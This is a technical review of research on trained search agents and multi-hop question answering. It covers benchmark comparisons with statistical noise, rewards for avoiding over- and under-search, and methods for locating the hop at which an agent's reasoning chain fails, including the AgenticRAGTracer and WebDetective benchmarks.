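| Search-GRT | Search-R1, run again | +1.0 | +9.1 | +9.2 |
| PL-Search | AutoRefine, published scores | −0.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| SOAR | AutoRefine, run again | +1.7 | +3.7 | +4.7 |
| SE-Search | AutoRefine, published scores | −0.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |

If two agents answered different random sets of questions, chance could produce a difference of about 3 points in the multi-hop mean, or 1 point without Bamboogle. The agents answer the same questions, so differences due to chance are somewhat smaller. Random variation in training can add another point or two.

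By this standard, SE-Search's multi-hop gain is too small to be convincing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced this agent in *SE-Search*. It keeps a running memory of useful facts and earns extra rewards for varied queries. More than half of its gain comes from 10 Bamboogle questions. It did better than AutoRefine on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but 3 points worse on 2WikiMultihopQA. Another comparison in the paper gives the full system's Bamboogle score as 0.328 instead of 0.424, a difference of 12 questions.

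SOAR separates what the model remembers from what it retrieves, and rewards the model for naming the source it used. Its gain over AutoRefine depends on which AutoRefine result is the baseline. SOAR averaged 0.414, which is 2.8 points above the 0.386 that Huang and colleagues got when they retrained AutoRefine, but less than a point above AutoRefine's published average of 0.405. Training both agents in the same laboratory is normally fairer, but the retrained AutoRefine scored 6 points below its published result on HotpotQA, so that run may have scored low by chance.

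Search-GRT improved on one version of Search-R1 by far more than chance would explain. During training, Kumar and colleagues limited each search to passages similar to the known evidence, so the agent found useful text more often and earned more rewards. The single-hop mean barely changed, which suggests that the agent did not simply learn a better answer style. But Search-GRT's scores, 0.479 on single-hop questions and 0.297 on multi-hop ones, are almost the same as the 0.477 and 0.294 of the Search-R1 v0.3 agent, which Huang and colleagues trained without limiting searches this way.

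Repeating a comparison with many models gives the best evidence of a real improvement. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained their PL-Search agent to write a list of sub-questions before its first search, and compared it with AutoRefine on 12 models from three families. PL-Search scored higher on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue with all 12 models. It scored lower on Bamboogle with three of them, so testing on that dataset alone could have been misleading. The average multi-hop gain was 4 points, excluding one model that AutoRefine failed to train properly.

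Planning may not explain the whole gain, because most of the PL-Search agents first trained on 4,500 worked examples that AutoRefine did not use. When Qian and colleagues removed the reward for following the plan, the multi-hop means of two 3B models fell by 1.7 and 2.5 points. Planning therefore seems to account for at least part of the gain, although each drop comes from a single comparison and is close to the size of the noise.

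The highest averages for 3B agents are too close to rank, because ordinary variation between training runs could reverse the order of any two adjacent scores. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.428, which is statistically indistinguishable, according to the paper, from the 0.430 of an earlier agent, Thinker. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) reports 0.440, and *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.442.

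A high score on Bamboogle can also raise an agent's rank. Liang and colleagues list a 3B agent, trained with a method called GiGPO, that averages 0.421, compared with 0.405 for AutoRefine. It scores 0.641 on Bamboogle, while no other agent in their comparison scores above 0.464. This difference is too large to be chance, and may reflect a difference in how its developers ran the test. On the other six datasets, which contain more than 99% of the questions, GiGPO averages 0.384 and AutoRefine 0.415.

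## Adaptive-RAG: deciding how often to search

A single-hop question should need at most one search, while a multi-hop question usually needs several, so testing on both can show whether a system adjusts how much it searches to suit the question. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) built a system that chooses its method before searching. A small language model classifies the question, and the system then answers from memory, uses plain RAG, or searches repeatedly with IRCoT.

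No dataset labelled questions with the method each one required, so the researchers had to create labels to train the classifier. They ran all three methods on 400 questions from each of six datasets and labelled each question with the method that answered it correctly with the fewest searches. If all three failed, they labelled the question for one search if it came from a single-hop dataset and for repeated search if it came from a multi-hop dataset. They also added questions labelled by dataset alone. A HotpotQA question that one passage can answer may therefore be labelled for repeated search, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognize each dataset's style.

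The table shows mean results for a 3-billion-parameter model on three single-hop sets (SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA) and three multi-hop sets (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA). Time is relative to plain RAG.

| Method | Single-hop EM | Steps | Time | Multi-hop EM | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always from memory | 14.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always one search | 39.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
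| Adaptive-RAG | 38.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Always repeated search | 38.9 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 39.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Repeated search scored 9 points higher than a single search on multi-hop questions. On single-hop questions, it scored no higher and took more than nine times as long. Adaptive-RAG avoided most of that extra time, but it scored 4 points below repeated search on multi-hop questions. Most of that gap came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where Adaptive-RAG scored 40.6, compared with 49.6 for repeated search and 41.6 for a single search.

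With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG scored almost the same as repeated search over all six datasets (38.0 versus 38.1) and took less than half the time. However, GPT-3.5 scored 35.8 without searching, which left less room for searching to help.

The classifier chose the labelled method only 55% of the time. It recognized 31% of the questions that the model could answer from memory and 65% of those that needed repeated search. Sending a question to repeated search unnecessarily adds the most time. A question took 27 seconds with repeated search and 3 with a single search, so the 38% of questions sent to repeated search used about 86% of the total time.

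A perfect classifier would have scored 45.0 with an average of 1.3 steps. That is 6 points above always searching repeatedly, so a simpler method must sometimes have been right where repeated search was wrong. A real classifier is unlikely to reach this score, because it would have to predict which method will succeed, even when the success is due to luck. Tang and colleagues noted in their review of RAG that such a system can't detect bad choices without also running the methods it didn't choose.

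Predicting the number of hops correctly may not help much either. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, tested five systems on invented aerospace requirements, scoring the documents that each answer cited. Letting an agent search repeatedly lowered citation F1 by 0.19 to 0.30 on questions of one or two hops, and helped only on longer ones. A simple classifier predicted the number of hops well, with an F1 of up to 0.86. But the system that used it scored about the same as one that always searched once and then followed links between documents (0.559 and 0.569 in two versions of the test, against 0.551 and 0.571).

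### Searching too much and too little

A search agent decides after every search whether to search again, so it can recover from a bad first guess, but it also has more chances to make a mistake. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two errors. Over-search is a search for a query the model could have answered from memory and the text it already had. Under-search is a step where the model doesn't search and writes something wrong.

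On four multi-hop datasets, 28% of Search-R1's searches counted as over-search, and 34% of its steps without a search counted as under-search. For R1-Searcher, another trained agent, the figures were 20% and 63%. The under-search figures are probably too high, because some of the steps counted may contain reasoning errors that no search would fix.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, measured two forms of over-search on both kinds of question. A search is unnecessary if the model could have answered the whole question from memory, and redundant if the agent already had enough evidence. The table's "unnecessary" column gives the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent still searched, and the "redundant" column gives the share of all searches that were redundant. The agents have 7 billion parameters, and a model graded their answers. The HiPRAG and SAAS agents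 were trained with rewards for better search decisions.

| Agent | Questions | Correct (%) | Searches per question | Unnecessary (%) | Redundant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | single-hop | 52.9 | 1.2 | 94 | 25 |
| Search-R1 | multi-hop | 35.3 | 1.3 | 74 | 14 |
| HiPRAG | single-hop | 58.9 | 2.0 | 100 | 21 |
| HiPRAG | multi-hop | 43.0 | 2.3 | 100 | 18 |
| SAAS | single-hop | 56.4 | 0.8 | 43 | 7 |
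| SAAS | multi-hop | 42.9 | 1.1 | 48 | 5 |

Search-R1 made nearly the same number of searches on single-hop and multi-hop questions, so more of its searches were redundant on the easier single-hop ones. Factors other than the number of hops also affect redundancy, since 13% of its searches were redundant on PopQA (single-hop) and 25% on Bamboogle (multi-hop).

Search counts also differ between papers. The 3B version of Search-R1 averaged 1.5 searches per question in the SAAS experiments but 2.5 in results that *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took from an earlier paper. In those results, it did adapt to the type of question, averaging 1.6 searches on single-hop questions and 3.1 on multi-hop ones.

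### Rewards for stopping at the right time

Rewarding an agent only for its final answer gives it no reason to limit its searches. When Tang and colleagues trained an agent this way, the share of redundant searches rose to about half. When they subtracted a fixed penalty for each search, the agent began to avoid searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalized agent, and training collapsed around step 250.

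The SAAS penalty depends on the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search carries a penalty. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty is

α × max(0, N − N_min),

where α sets its strength, N is the number of searches and N_min is the fewest in any successful attempt. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after the agent has learned to search. When the researchers applied it from the start, the 3B agent's average accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

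In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded individual steps. They put each search query to the model on its own, and counted the search as over-search if the answer from memory matched what the agent had concluded from the search. A second model checked the steps without a search. A correct answer in the right format earned

1 + 0.4 × (steps without either error / all steps).

The paper reports that over-search fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but the two figures come from different detection methods. With the same detector and the same 7B model, over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

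Reducing one error alone made the other worse. Rewarding a 3B model only for avoiding over-search cut over-search from 6.1% to 4.9% but raised under-search from 47.5% to 52.7%. Rewarding it only for avoiding under-search cut under-search to 16.9% but raised over-search slightly to 6.6%. Accuracy, the share of answers containing the reference answer, was 59.3% without the step reward, 58.8% with only the reward for avoiding over-search, 63.3% with only the reward for avoiding under-search, and 64.1% with both. Most of the gain therefore came from getting the agent to search when it needed to.

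### Answering without opening a passage

An agent can also search and then ignore most of what it found. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that returned short snippets from five passages and another that opened a passage in full. They instructed the agents to open at least one passage unless a snippet contained the exact answer.

GPT-5-mini, set to minimal reasoning, answered from the snippets alone on at least 22% of HotpotQA questions, 26% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 62% of MuSiQue questions. On MuSiQue, it gave about 78% of its wrong answers without opening anything.

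The researchers then made the program reject any answer until the agent had opened a passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on the questions where the agent had skipped reading. The table shows the effect on all 1,000 questions from each dataset, with a model judge marking the answers.

| Dataset | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Retrieved tokens before | Retrieved tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
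| HotpotQA | 79.6 | 82.8 | 8,227 | 9,011 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.4 | 69.7 | 12,721 | 14,783 |
| MuSiQue | 34.2 | 43.6 | 9,711 | 14,192 |

The extra accuracy was not free. On MuSiQue, the agent retrieved 46% more text per question and 15% more per correct answer.

The rule did not help when the same model reasoned at medium effort, where it already read more often. In tests of 100 questions per dataset, accuracy did not change on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4 on MuSiQue, though only the 7-point fall was statistically significant. On 2WikiMultihopQA, all eight answers that changed from right to wrong under the rule came from runs that reached the ten-step limit.

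Giving a model more room to reason can make it read less. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget for hidden reasoning, it more often answered without opening a passage on all three datasets, by 43 points on MuSiQue, and got fewer questions right. Larger models can stop early too. *CAVEAT* (2026), a shopping test, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never looked past the first of 88 result pages in its 50 failed runs on the hard version.

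### Accuracy and cost together

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, proposed a single measure, tokens per correctness:

total cost / number of correct answers,

where the cost of a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 0.25 for each token it reads, plus 500 for each search.

Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and half the questions are single-hop. Agent A searches once for each single-hop question and three times for each multi-hop one, a total of 200 searches. Agent B always searches three times, a total of 300. Both write 300 tokens per question. Each search returns 400 tokens of text, so it costs 500 + 0.25 × 400 = 600. Ignoring the tokens in the question and instructions, A's total cost is 30,000 + 120,000 = 150,000, or 2,500 per correct answer. B's is 30,000 + 180,000 = 210,000,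 or 3,500 per correct answer. The agents would tie in an accuracy table, although B costs 40% more.

An agent that searched twice on every question would average as many searches as A without adapting. Researchers therefore need to report search counts separately for each kind of question.

Qi and colleagues trained agents that reached nearly equal accuracy with different numbers of searches. Their training gives a larger reward for a correct answer if the agent's decisions to search or answer match its own estimate of whether it can answer. The 3B agent averaged 41.7% by exact match with 1.60 searches per question. Without that extra reward, it averaged 41.9% with 2.14 searches. A version that rewarded only avoiding under-search reached 42.4%, but with 2.56 searches. The differences in accuracy are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the reduction in searches is much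 clearer than any change in accuracy.

Xie and colleagues found that on answerable questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini levelled off at around seven searches while its cost kept rising. Across nine models, searching raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points but lowered the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 7 points.

### When an extra search is a check

An extra search on a single-hop question may be a useful check, but the definitions of over-search don't distinguish useful checks from unnecessary searches. HiPRAG's test flags a search when the model's memory agrees with the result, so it also flags searches that confirm an answer the model doubted, even though the agent couldn't have known that the two agreed before searching.

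Whether checking pays depends on how often it does harm. Let r be the probability that the agent's current answer is right, f the chance that another search corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

(1 − r) × f − r × s.

If r is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the search helps only if s is below about 3%.

Further searching sometimes leads an agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a word quoted in an article about dragons. It had the correct word, "fluffy", by its eighth step, but it continued for four more turns, found paraphrases containing other words, and answered "softened".

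The evidence on single-hop datasets is mixed. In the SAAS experiments, the 7B HiPRAG agent made 2.0 searches per question on Natural Questions and got 56.0% right, while the SAAS agent made 0.7 and got 47.8%. The gap was similar for 3B agents. On TriviaQA, both 7B agents got 74.0% right, though HiPRAG made 2.0 searches per question and SAAS made 0.6. The agents also differ in training, so the gap on Natural Questions may not come from checking. In the Adaptive-RAG experiments, which used the same model throughout, repeated search gained less than a point on Natural Questions and lost 3 points on SQuAD.

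A better test would have the agent answer after every search and count how often the next search corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Xie and colleagues don't judge single searches, because an agent can switch between right and wrong answers along the way. They call it over-search only when accuracy over many questions stops improving while resource use keeps rising. By that standard, a search to check an answer is worthwhile if it raises accuracy enough to justify the resources it uses, and someone asking about a drug dose should accept using more than someone settling a bet. Searching on an easy question also lets the agent cite a passage for the reader to check, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

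## AgenticRAGTracer: the step at which a chain fails

The AgenticRAGTracer benchmark was built by You and colleagues to locate the hop at which an agent fails. Counting searches can show that an agent stopped too early, but not which hop it got wrong. MuSiQue includes the single-hop parts of each question. AgenticRAGTracer also includes every shorter multi-hop question in the chain, so researchers can ask an agent the two-, three- and four-hop versions and see where it starts to fail.

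### Growing a question one hop at a time

The researchers took random Wikipedia articles and removed those that appear in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. The language model GPT-4o-mini then wrote single-hop questions about each article. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it incorrectly closed-book but correctly after reading the article.

One of these questions asked what type of church Amherst, in the Australian state of Victoria, had by 1857. A search on the answer found an article about Wesleyanism, which gave the model material for a second question. Repeating this produced a chain of four:

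1. What type of church did Amherst have by 1857? (Wesleyan, or Methodist)
2. Which theological perspective goes with that church? (Arminianism)
3. Which Dutch Reformed theologian goes with that perspective? (Jacobus Arminius)
4. Where did he give his sermons on the Epistle to the Romans? (Amsterdam)

At each stage, the model merged the new question with the earlier ones and left out the intermediate answers. The four-hop version asks where "the Dutch Reformed theologian associated with the theological perspective of the church" in Amherst gave the sermons. It doesn't name the type of church or Arminius.

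Every multi-hop question then had to pass three checks, again with GPT-4o-mini. The model had to fail without any documents, fail when any one supporting document was missing, and answer correctly when it had them all. Other checks removed questions that revealed an intermediate answer or linked unrelated things, such as the 27 cardinals at a papal conclave and a rock band called 27. Finally, three people reviewed each question. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

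These checks depend heavily on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. As with MuSiQue's filters, a stronger model may remember the missing fact. The second check removes documents from a fixed set, but an agent can search for a way to do without them. A search for a Dutch Reformed theologian's sermons on the Epistle to the Romans might well find Arminius without any mention of Amherst. AgenticRAGTracer criticizes older datasets for overstating the number of hops, but its own labels have the same weakness. The third check, by contrast, discards sound questions that were merely too hard for GPT-4o-mini.

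The finished set has 1,305 questions, of which 588 are sequential like the Amherst chain and 717 begin with a comparison. One comparison question asks which of two stars, Omega Persei and HD 195564, has the higher effective temperature. Longer versions then ask which spacecraft measured the hotter star's parallax (Hipparcos) and how many entries that spacecraft's catalogue has (118,218), so half the hops in a four-hop "comparison" question are sequential. The third hop in this example is also easy to guess, since a spacecraft with a catalogue that large probably measured both stars.

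### Scores by number of hops

AgenticRAGTracer tested 13 models in the same agent program. Each model wrote a plan, then made one search at a time. The table gives exact-match scores for GPT-5, which did best on the longest sequential questions. The last column extrapolates from the two-hop score, assuming every step succeeds at the same rate.

| Form | Hops | Questions | GPT-5 (%) | Constant rate (%) |
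|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2 | 393 | 48.4 | – |
| Sequential | 3 | 111 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Sequential | 4 | 84 | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| Comparison | 2 | 471 | 76.2 | – |
| Comparison | 3 | 182 | 69.8 | 66.5 |
| Comparison | 4 | 64 | 26.6 | 58.1 |

On sequential questions, a score of 48.4% over two hops implies a success rate of √0.484, or about 70%, per step. Three or four steps at that rate would give almost exactly GPT-5's scores.

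The close fit is partly luck. GPT-5 answered only 19 of the 84 four-hop questions correctly, so that score has a margin of error of ±9 points, and the difference between its three-hop and four-hop scores could be due to chance. The fit also depends on how the answers are marked. When a model judged them, GPT-5 scored 70.0% on two-hop questions, 42.3% on three-hop and 39.3% on four-hop, whereas a constant success rate per hop would predict 58.6% on three-hop and 49.0% on four-hop.

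The comparison scores don't fit a constant rate. GPT-5 lost 6 points between two and three hops and 43 between three and four. All 13 models lost at least 21 points between three and four hops, so the last steps of those 64 questions are probably unusually hard.

The constant-rate formula already counts a chain as failed once any step fails, so errors carried from one step to the next can't by themselves make scores fall faster than it predicts. Scores fall faster only if the later steps are harder even for an agent that got the earlier ones right.

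In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They wrote 967 four-hop questions, many of which combine earlier results in the last step. One asks which Irish party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. There are 35 ways, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The models answered each sub-question twice, once given the correct earlier answers and once using their own.

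When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time if they had the correct earlier answers, and 33.0% of the time if they relied on their own. Most of the errors therefore came from the fourth step itself, and errors carried over from earlier steps added less than 5 percentage points. The closed-book, multiple-choice format probably masked some of the carried errors, since a model with a wrong earlier answer can still pick the right option.

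Studies of other long tasks often find a nearly constant failure rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explains agents' performance on a set of research-engineering tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three curve shapes and finds that a constant rate fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain task length, and then their success rate dropped suddenly.

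*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that some models' success rates fall more steeply on longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%. The paper attributes the difference to agents that persist in an error, but if the first error already makes the task fail, persisting in it can't lower the score further. Longer tasks may instead have harder steps.

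Newer models have superseded all 13 that You and colleagues tested, so the older models' scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Few newer results are available. In a November 2026 review, Tang and colleagues noted that researchers still mostly use older datasets and final-answer scores, and that benchmarks like AgenticRAGTracer are not yet widely used.

### How far along the chain agents got

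AgenticRAGTracer also uses the shorter versions of each three- or four-hop question to measure depth, the number of hops in the longest version that the agent answers correctly. An agent that can name Arminianism but fails both longer Amherst questions has a depth of 2. The paper then averages the depths. It evidently counts a correct answer to the full four-hop question as 4, since some of the averages on comparison questions are above 3.

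The table gives the results for six models on the 84 four-hop sequential questions and the average number of steps in correct and wrong runs.

| Model | Correct by exact match | Average depth | Steps when correct | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 2.40 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 2.11 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Grok-4 | 17 | 2.00 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
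| GPT-4o | 4 | 1.02 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0.93 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o's average depth of 1.02 means that it typically got no further than the single-hop question. Its final score of 4.8% does not show that its failures began well before the fourth hop. GPT-5's average depth includes the questions it got fully right. On the ones it failed, its average depth was about 1.9 if AgenticRAGTracer used exact match, or 1.4 if it used the judge.

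The measure records only the longest version the agent answers correctly, so an agent that fails the single-hop question but guesses the two-hop one still gets a depth of 2. The agent also answers each version in a separate run, so a depth of 2 shows only that it can answer the two-hop question when asked it directly. It may not have found both facts while working on the four-hop question.

Correct runs took about as many steps as the question had hops, while the number of steps in wrong runs varied much more. When they answered incorrectly, GPT-5 and o4-mini took almost twice as many steps as on questions they got right, whereas DeepSeek-R1 stopped after fewer than three. AgenticRAGTracer concludes that success depends on matching the number of steps to the structure of the question.

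The match in correct runs is partly due to the instructions, which told the models not to skip or add steps. For most models, the average also comes from only a handful of questions. The long wrong runs may be a result of failure, since an agent that can't find a fact may keep searching. Stopping early is more clearly a cause. *MC-Search* (2026), which tests agents that search both text and images, reports that scores dropped sharply when an agent made at least three fewer searches than needed, because later reasoning could not make up for the missing evidence.

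The step counts for three-hop questions are less reliable. In the published table, they are almost identical for sequential and comparison questions with every model, even in runs that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers may have pooled the two question types or copied one set of figures by mistake.

Agents could also choose how many passages each search returned. GPT-4o asked for fewer than two on average and GPT-5 for three to five. The researchers attributed GPT-4o's poor results to this difference, but it can't be the whole reason, because Grok-3 asked for nearly five passages every time and also answered only 4 of the 84 questions correctly.

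### A bad plan

AgenticRAGTracer attributes most failures to how the agent first divides the question. The paper supports this with one worked example and doesn't count how many failures began that way, but the example shows clearly how a chain goes wrong.

The question is one 49-word sentence. It starts from a player who kicked a 27-yard field goal for the 2009 UCLA Bruins, a college football team. The agent has to work out which professional team he beat with his sixth career game-winner, which city that team plays in, and which broader trading area is centered on that city's metropolitan area.

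The player is Kai Forbath, whose sixth career game-winner was against the Atlanta Falcons. Atlanta's trading area is the Atlanta–Athens-Clarke–Sandy Springs Combined Statistical Area. In its plan, the agent attached the words "sixth career game-winner" to the college field goal and put them in the first search. The second step then had nothing to identify the opposing team, so the agent made up a condition and planned to look for the first professional team Forbath faced.

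The first search still found Forbath. The second correctly found that his first professional game was against the Minnesota Vikings. The agent then found the trading area around Minneapolis and gave that as its answer. Every search after the plan returned what the agent asked for, but from the second one on, the agent was asking about the wrong team.

The error is partly due to the question's wording. The words "in his sixth career game-winner" come directly after the name of the 2009 college team, and many people would read them as the agent did. A person would probably have split the question into two sentences. Such problems are likely to be more common in longer questions, because each extension adds another clause to a model-written sentence.

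Some agents cannot recover from such a mistake. In the GRASP agent, a separate process answers each sub-question and passes its answer on. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledged that nothing can revise an answer once it has been passed on, so one wrong answer leaves all the later processes working on a chain that can no longer succeed.

In the Forbath case, "the step that failed" could refer to either of two steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where an error originates from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. Here the error originated in the plan, but the agent could still have succeeded if it had searched for the right game at the second step.

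### Faults inserted at a known hop

Methods for locating the start of a failure are hard to check because nobody can be certain where an ordinary failure began. In their August 2026 experiment with three-hop MuSiQue questions, Pothuru and colleagues therefore caused the failures themselves. They took questions that an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly and, at one hop, deleted the search results, replaced them with irrelevant text, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent then continued and could search again.

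It usually recovered. The final answer was still correct in 82% to 84% of cases, whichever hop the researchers spoiled. That left 100 failures, and they asked three diagnostic methods to name the spoiled hop in each:

- Word coverage looks for the words of the correct final answer in the evidence from each hop, and blames the earliest hop where too few of them appear.
- A model judge reads the whole record of the run and names the earliest hop where the agent went wrong.
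- Repair reruns the search at one hop at a time, leaves the other hops as they were, and blames the first hop whose repair makes the answer correct.

All three methods had access to the correct answer, which someone diagnosing a real failure may not have. The table shows the percentage of failures for which each method correctly identified the hop that failed.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Hop 2 (36) | Hop 3 (21) | All 100 |
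|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 91 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Model judge | 26 | 25 | 43 | 29 |
| Repair | 51 | 25 | 48 | 41 |
| Always blame hop 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

No method beat the rule of always choosing the first hop as the failed step. Word coverage is nearly the same rule, since it chose the first hop in 96% of the failures. The first hop is supposed to find a bridge entity, so its evidence normally lacks the final answer and looks deficient even when nothing is wrong with it.

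Another reason not to blame the earliest suspicious step is that the agent can make up for a bad search with a later one. *StepGap* (2026) describes a program that flags steps with gaps in their evidence. It flagged at least one step in 56 of 69 wrong answers, but also in 12 of 13 correct ones.

Repairing one hop at a time can also misidentify the step that caused the failure. If an error in the first hop leads the agent to search for the wrong thing in the second, fixing only the first leaves the wrong search in place, and the answer stays wrong. Repairing the second hop might restore the answer, and the method would then attribute the failure to the second hop, even though the error began in the first.

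In a second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage. One question asks for the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. Husodo was born in Indonesia, the other country is East Timor, and the president in the reference answer is Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second hop, and the agent concluded that the text did not name the president. Word coverage placed the fault at hop 1, and the judge placed it at hop 3, where the answer was visibly missing. Only repair correctly placed it at hop 2.

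Across all questions in this experiment, including those from HotpotQA, the judge was right in 43% of failures at hop 1, 49% at hop 2 and 57% at hop 3. Repair was right in 88% at hop 1 and 59% at hop 2. The researchers let repair test only the first two hops, so it has no fair score for hop 3. A version that let the agent redo all its later searches after each repair was right in 92% of failures at hop 1 but only 14% at hop 2, probably because restarting from hop 1 also gives the agent a chance to avoid the fault at hop 2.

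Blaming too early a step matters less when the aim is to fix the answer, because the agent repeats some good work but still replaces the faulty part. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find the earliest failure in a run, keep everything before it and redo the rest. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this repaired 21.8% of one agent's failed runs, compared with 12.2% for starting again. For Search-R1, the advantage was smaller, at 19.8% compared with 16.6%. The word-coverage method is a rough adaptation of this system, so its zeros are weak evidence about the trained version.

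Some of the 100 failures may have come from the agent's own randomness rather than the inserted faults. Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run a control without faults. Fewer than one in five of the runs with inserted faults failed, so even a small rate of chance failures would account for a noticeable share of the total, and no method could have found the cause of those chance failures.

Inserted faults may also be a poor model of natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks for other kinds of agent task. On one, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize inserted errors in particular, although the two groups also contained different kinds of task.

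*VERSE* (2026) reports a similar drop for a model that diagnoses failed runs. The model named the exact faulty step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with one inserted fault, but its first choice matched a step marked by human annotators in only 22.6% of 208 ordinary failures.

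## WebDetective and AgentHop: finding evidence and using it

Even if we know the hop where a chain failed, we still don't know whether the agent lacked a fact or had it and answered wrongly anyway. Better searching would help only in the first case. The benchmarks WebDetective and AgentHop record what an agent found as well as what it answered, so they can separate the two cases, at least roughly.

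### Questions that give away the path

Most multi-hop questions specify what the agent must look up. For example, "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists every step, so an agent that can parse the question already has a plan. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this path-hinting and gives HotpotQA as the classic case.

Other questions list attributes of the answer. One asks for a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The agent can check candidates against the list without having to follow a path. Song and colleagues called this specification-hinting and gave BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, as their example.

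The question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" gives neither kind of help. It is a single-hop question on the real Wikipedia. WebDetective starts from such questions, removes the direct link between the subject and the answer, and looks for the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links. In this case, Kane's page names his brother Chad, Chad's page names his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page names her husband Graham. WebDetective then hides each name everywhere except on the page before it in the chain, so an agent can't learn about Nicole without opening Chad's page.

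The agent also has to work out why the chain answers the question. The husband of a man's brother's stepmother is the man's father only if the two brothers have the same father, and none of the three links includes that fact.

The questions had to pass the same three checks as those in AgenticRAGTracer, with the language model Qwen3-235B in place of GPT-4o-mini. Two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200, which averaged 2.85 hops.

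### Sufficient knowledge and correct answers

An agent has sufficient knowledge if it has every fact in the chain. It can get a fact by opening the page that contains it or know the fact already, which the researchers test with prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". They also accept other routes if a model judge can answer the question from the pages the agent opened. For example, one question asks which compilation album includes a certain song by the band Belle and Sebastian. The intended chain goes through the single that had the song as its B-side, but an agent can also find the album in the band's discography.

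To measure how well an agent uses its knowledge, let S be the number of questions for which it has sufficient knowledge, C the number of those it answers correctly, and A the number of questions it attempts at all. The knowledge-use score combines C / S and C / A in the same way that token F1 combines recall and precision, which simplifies to

2 × C / (S + A).

Song and colleagues tested 25 models with up to 40 tool calls per question. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions, more than any other model, but answered only 50.5% correctly. The most accurate model, o3-Pro, answered 56.0% correctly. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

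The published scores are precise enough to work out how many questions fall into each category. The table does this for four models.

| Model | Sufficient knowledge: right | Wrong | Refused | Insufficient knowledge: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 69 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 2 |
| o3-Pro | 83 | 56 | 3 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 84 | 34 | 30 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 18 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 24 | 58 |

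GPT-5 failed on 99 questions, even though it had sufficient knowledge to answer 70 of them. Song and colleagues concluded from results like this that combining evidence is the main bottleneck.

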